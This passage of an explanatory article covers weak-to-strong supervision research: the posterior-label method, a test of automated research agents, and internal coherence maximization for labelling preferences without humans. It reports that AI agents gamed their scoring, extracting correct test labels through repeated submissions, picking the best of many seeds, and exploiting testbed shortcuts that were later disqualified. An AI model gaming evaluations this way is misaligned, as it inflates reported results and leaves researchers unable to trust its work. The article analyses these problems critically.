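5. Repeat twice, with the trained student's predictions informing the reliability estimates.

In the wool jumper example, the weak supervisor wrongly prefers the long answer with the hot wash (answer 2). Suppose the base model's margins give the short, correct answer 1 a 70% prior. Suppose also that, on pairs like this, the supervisor picks answer 1 in 60% of cases where it is better and in 30% of cases where it is worse. Then

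P(answer 1 is better) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 57%

The new label favors the right answer because the student's prior was strong enough to outweigh the weak label. If the margins had been close to zero, with a prior of 52%, the new label would have put 38% on the right answer and 62% on the hot wash, almost the same as the supervisor's original 65%. The method can only correct labels where the base model clearly favors one answer.

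A transfer test gave results that fit this. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to the math and coding testbeds, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods themselves. The better one reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on math but did worse than the weak teacher on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code than for math. The researchers don't name that method, though the description would fit posterior labels.

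### How much of the 0.97 is real

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each submission returned a score on the test data. The researchers acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which gives inflated results because it is used for tuning. In one extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the best version, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

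The study doesn't report the numbers needed to calculate the size of this effect, but suppose the test set has 2,000 comparisons and the ceiling is 10 points above the supervisor. If chance moves a model's measured accuracy by about 0.9 points from seed to seed, the best of 100 equally good models will score about 2.25 points above their average. That would add roughly 0.2 to PGR, nearly as much as the human baseline. One round of seed selection couldn't raise PGR from 0.23 to 0.97, but several successive rounds could add more.

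Agents also extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. They did this for the five comparisons they were least sure about, which in the illustration could add at most 0.025 to the PGR. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

The simpler methods' scores also call for caution. The confidence curriculum trains on the most confident half of the weak labels, then continues on all of them at a lower learning rate. It differs only slightly from one of the four hand-tuned methods, yet it scored 0.68, while none of those four scored above 0.23. The curriculum may really be that much better, but it seems more likely that much of the difference comes from a long search over settings, scored on the test data.

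The transfer to math is the best evidence that the improvement is more than luck, because the agents had developed the method on chat data. It isn't conclusive, since the math and coding testbeds had weaknesses too. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually the right one, and another ran the programs against tests instead of judging them. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. But methods built on such shortcuts also did well on the out-of-distribution tests, so passing those tests doesn't prove that a method is sound. The researchers recommend checking agents' methods on entirely new datasets. In the follow-up paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents optimize several public safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability, which makes a trick that works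 on only one test less useful.

A fair estimate for fresh chat data would be well above 0.23 and below 0.97, and nobody has measured it.

### A production model with weak opinions

Wen and colleagues then tried the posterior-label method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. (Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the one that scored 0.78 on chat.) The best configuration improved held-out accuracy by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

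The researchers traced the failure to the first step, in which the base model chooses between A and B. Its margins on the production comparisons were too small to correct many labels. When margins are that small, the method returns roughly the weak labels it started with, as in the jumper example with a 52% prior.

Taken at face value, this supports the third explanation, since a pretrained model much larger than any in the agents' experiments gave no clear prediction of which chatbot answer people would prefer. But Wen and colleagues suspect that the model could predict this and that they failed to elicit it. They read its prediction from a single token, the letter A or B, without letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to longer continuations.

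The problem may also be specific to this method. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap of an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the winning one used about 2,000 training examples from simple templates or public datasets. This shows that automated research can work on production models, but it provides little evidence about weak labels because the agent designed the training and did not judge which answers were better.

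### Reward models without human labels

Earlier work on the same Claude model gives a reason to believe that the opinion was there. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which a Llama model labeled the Alpaca comparisons itself, also covered Sonnet 4. Its algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), drops the weak supervisor altogether and searches for the set of labels with the highest score

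U = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − (number of contradictions)

Here yᵢ is the label of comparison xᵢ, P is the pretrained model's probability for that label when the prompt contains the others, and α balances the two terms. The sum is high when the labels follow one idea that the model recognizes, because it can then guess each label from the rest. The search works as follows:

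1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and let the model label it, with the existing labels in the prompt.
3. If this creates a contradiction, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both being true, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the new label if U goes up. If U goes down, accept it only with a probability that shrinks as the search continues.
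5. Repeat, returning to earlier examples so that bad early labels can change.

Without the contradiction rule, the search on Alpaca almost always ended up giving every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

The researchers compared ICM with simpler ways of getting at the same pretrained Llama models' knowledge:

| Method | Math solutions (GSM8K) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Chat preferences (Alpaca) |
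| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking directly | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| CCS probe | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Finetuning on ICM's labels | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Finetuning on given labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% |

The given labels are correct ones for the first two datasets and one person's choice per comparison for Alpaca.

On Alpaca, the model reached 68.0% after training on labels it had produced itself, even though asking it directly was no better than guessing. Small A-or-B margins are therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't know what people prefer. They are also not specific to preferences, since asking directly failed on math too.

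The table gives some support to the idea that preferences are harder to elicit than facts. The CCS probe recovered part of the model's knowledge about math and almost none about chat. The final accuracy on Alpaca is also much lower, though noise in the human choices limits how high it can be. With 933 test comparisons and models that disagree on a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so ICM's 2.5-point lead over human labels is suggestive at best.

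The models also learned more from ICM's labels than from equally accurate labels with random errors. In weak-to-strong training, random errors usually do less harm than the supervisor's own. ICM's labels probably differ because their errors come from the student's own concept, so training on them doesn't teach it a different rule.

For Sonnet 4, the researchers used a version of ICM suited to long production data. It splits the comparisons into groups, finetunes the pretrained model on all but one group, relabels the group left out, and repeats. They trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons labeled this way, and it scored 0.79 on RewardBench. It beat a reward model trained on 512 production-grade human labels by 6%.

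However, Sonnet 4 did better with 5,000 human labels than with ICM. Much of the difference came from two difficult parts of RewardBench, chat comparisons and math. Most of the reward models were close to guessing on both, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. Some of what a model learns from human labels is therefore hard to elicit, at least with ICM. If a weak supervisor has also failed to learn it, the student cannot reach that part of the ceiling.

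The gap mattered less when the researchers used the reward models to train assistants. After 250,000 training episodes each, the two assistants were about equally good overall, but a production reward model scored the one trained without human labels higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. If preferences were what pretraining leaves out, we would expect the opposite. But Anthropic also trained the grader, which may score chat answers much as the pretrained model does.

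*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to moral judgments. ICM labeled 4,000 examples, and a Mistral-based reward model trained on them labeled the rest. The final reward model was right 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels.

A model's default values won't match everyone's, though, and a few human labels can help where they don't. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how people from different countries would answer survey questions. It then reran the search with the human answers fixed for the four questions on which the model was least confident. Accuracy improved substantially for the three groups on which the model had done worst, including a 33% gain for Nigeria, but did not change significantly for the others. Nobody seems to have tried this with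 labels from a weak supervisor instead of humans.
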